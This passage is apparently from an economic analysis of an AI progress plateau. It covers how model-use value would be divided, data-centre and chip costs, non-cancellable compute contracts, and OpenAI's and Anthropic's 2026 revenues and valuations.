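In the office example, $60 of the office's $200 monthly payment went to model A's developer. Suppose running the model costs $15 in computing. The table shows how the $1,000 of monthly value is divided as competition spreads. The software firm's share is calculated before subtracting its other costs.

| | Office | Software firm | Developer or host | Owner of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
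| Before the plateau | $800 | $140 | $45 | $15 |
| Open-weight models match A | $800 | $180 | $5 | $15 |
| Software firms also compete | $940 | $40 | $5 | $15 |
| Computing is also in surplus | $947 | $40 | $5 | $8 |

The developer's share falls by almost 90 percent. The software firm gains first, but it keeps the saving only if other firms can't easily copy its product. Years of knowledge about the errors in clients' ledgers might protect it, but a clever prompt for drafting letters would not. Some software firms may also become rivals to the developers. The coding company Cursor sells access to frontier models, learns which of the models' changes its users accept, and trains its own models on those choices.

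Lower prices would also create some new value by making more jobs worth automating. Suppose automating a small job, such as reminding clients about missing receipts, would save the office $30 a month but cost $40 in model use at the old prices. If the price of model use fell by two thirds, it would cost about $13, and the office would come out about $17 a month ahead.

### Data centres and chips

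Companies have already made spending commitments that assume demand will keep growing. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. The rest includes equipment, energy and some commitments unrelated to data centres. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

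A plateau would leave many of these companies with more computers than they needed, at least for a while. If training takes half of all computing, as in Amodei's equilibrium, ending it would double the capacity available for serving customers. Wider adoption could eventually use that capacity, but adoption takes years and the payments would already be due. Owners would probably lower their prices to keep the machines in use.

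Much then depends on how long the chips last. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre. If a centre costs $10 billion, its owner can recover the $2 billion spent on the building over 30 years, at about $70 million a year. Recovering the $8 billion spent on equipment takes $1.6 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $1 billion a year if it lasts eight.

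If models stopped improving, chips could stay useful for longer. Nobody would release a larger model that ran well only on the newest hardware, so a chip that ran a model in 2026 could still run it in 2034. But a working chip can lose its earning power if newer ones do the same job for less. If new hardware keeps providing 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, it will provide 5.4 times as much after five years. The owner of a five-year-old chip could then charge about 19 percent of the original price for its use. The loss would be smaller if falling sales slowed chipmakers' progress.

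### Bills that continue after training stops

A developer can stop training overnight, but it may have to keep paying for the computers, which would weaken the optimistic case's assumption that it can stop spending on research. Anthropic's filing lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that the company can't cancel 70 percent of that, or about $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace the $441 billion equals more than six years of total revenue.

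Amodei described this danger in February. Reserving or building a data centre takes one to two years (Fortune, 2026), so developers have to order computing based on revenue they do not yet have. SmarterX quotes him as saying that a company that plans for tenfold growth and gets fivefold would "go bankrupt". A plateau might bring far less than fivefold growth.

OpenAI has committed to about $600 billion of computing through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, according to The Next Web. It was counting on much higher revenue to pay for this. Ghaffary (2026) reported in February that the company forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* quotes the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, who warned that without faster growth the contracts would be "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history".

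#### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations. 虎嗅网 reports that in October the company had still expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. The weak reception of GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. The model's share of spending on model access was 5.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage.

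This was a little like a plateau for OpenAI's sales, because the new model gave customers few reasons to spend more. Revenue stopped rising but did not fall, which fits the view that people will keep paying for models they already find useful. But two months is a short test, and the annualized figure is an informal projection from a brief period. OpenAI's rivals were also still improving. In a general plateau, customers could not have left for a better model, although they might have left for a cheaper one.

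Flat revenue is a serious problem for a company with OpenAI's costs. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. 虎嗅网 puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's revenue must have been about $10 billion and its costs about $23.5 billion. To break even, it would have had to cut those costs by 57 percent. Ending research might have been enough, since OpenAI spent much more on research than on running its models in 2025. But it would also have had to get out of the computing contracts.

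OpenAI has time to adjust. Forlini cites a source who says the company holds $130 billion, and 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, it could operate for about three years without raising more money.

### Why shareholders could lose while users gain

A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, so even a profitable developer can disappoint them. Landymore puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at its stock-market debut in November. Four quarters like its third, at an 11 percent margin, would produce about $7.4 billion of adjusted operating profit. At that rate, Anthropic would take about 200 years to earn $1.5 trillion.

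If progress stopped, Anthropic no longer had research costs, and its operating margin rose to 50 percent, its annual profit would be about $34 billion at the third-quarter revenue pace. If investors paid 20 times annual profit, the company would need $75 billion of profit to be worth $1.5 trillion. That would take $150 billion of revenue, or 2.2 times the third-quarter pace. Wider adoption could plausibly bring that much growth even if the models never improved. But if rivals forced Anthropic to halve its prices and its costs per unit of use stayed the same, the 50 percent margin would fall to zero, and more sales would not restore it.

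Customers could keep using the models even if the developer failed. The money for training would already be spent, so a model would be worth running as long as the price covered computing, staff and other running costs. Creditors who took over the company would have good reason to keep selling access, or to sell the weights to someone who would. A new owner of the computers might have bought them for a fraction of their original cost and could charge less for their use. Customers of a closed model might still face an interruption during the handover, unlike users running an open-weight model on their own machines.
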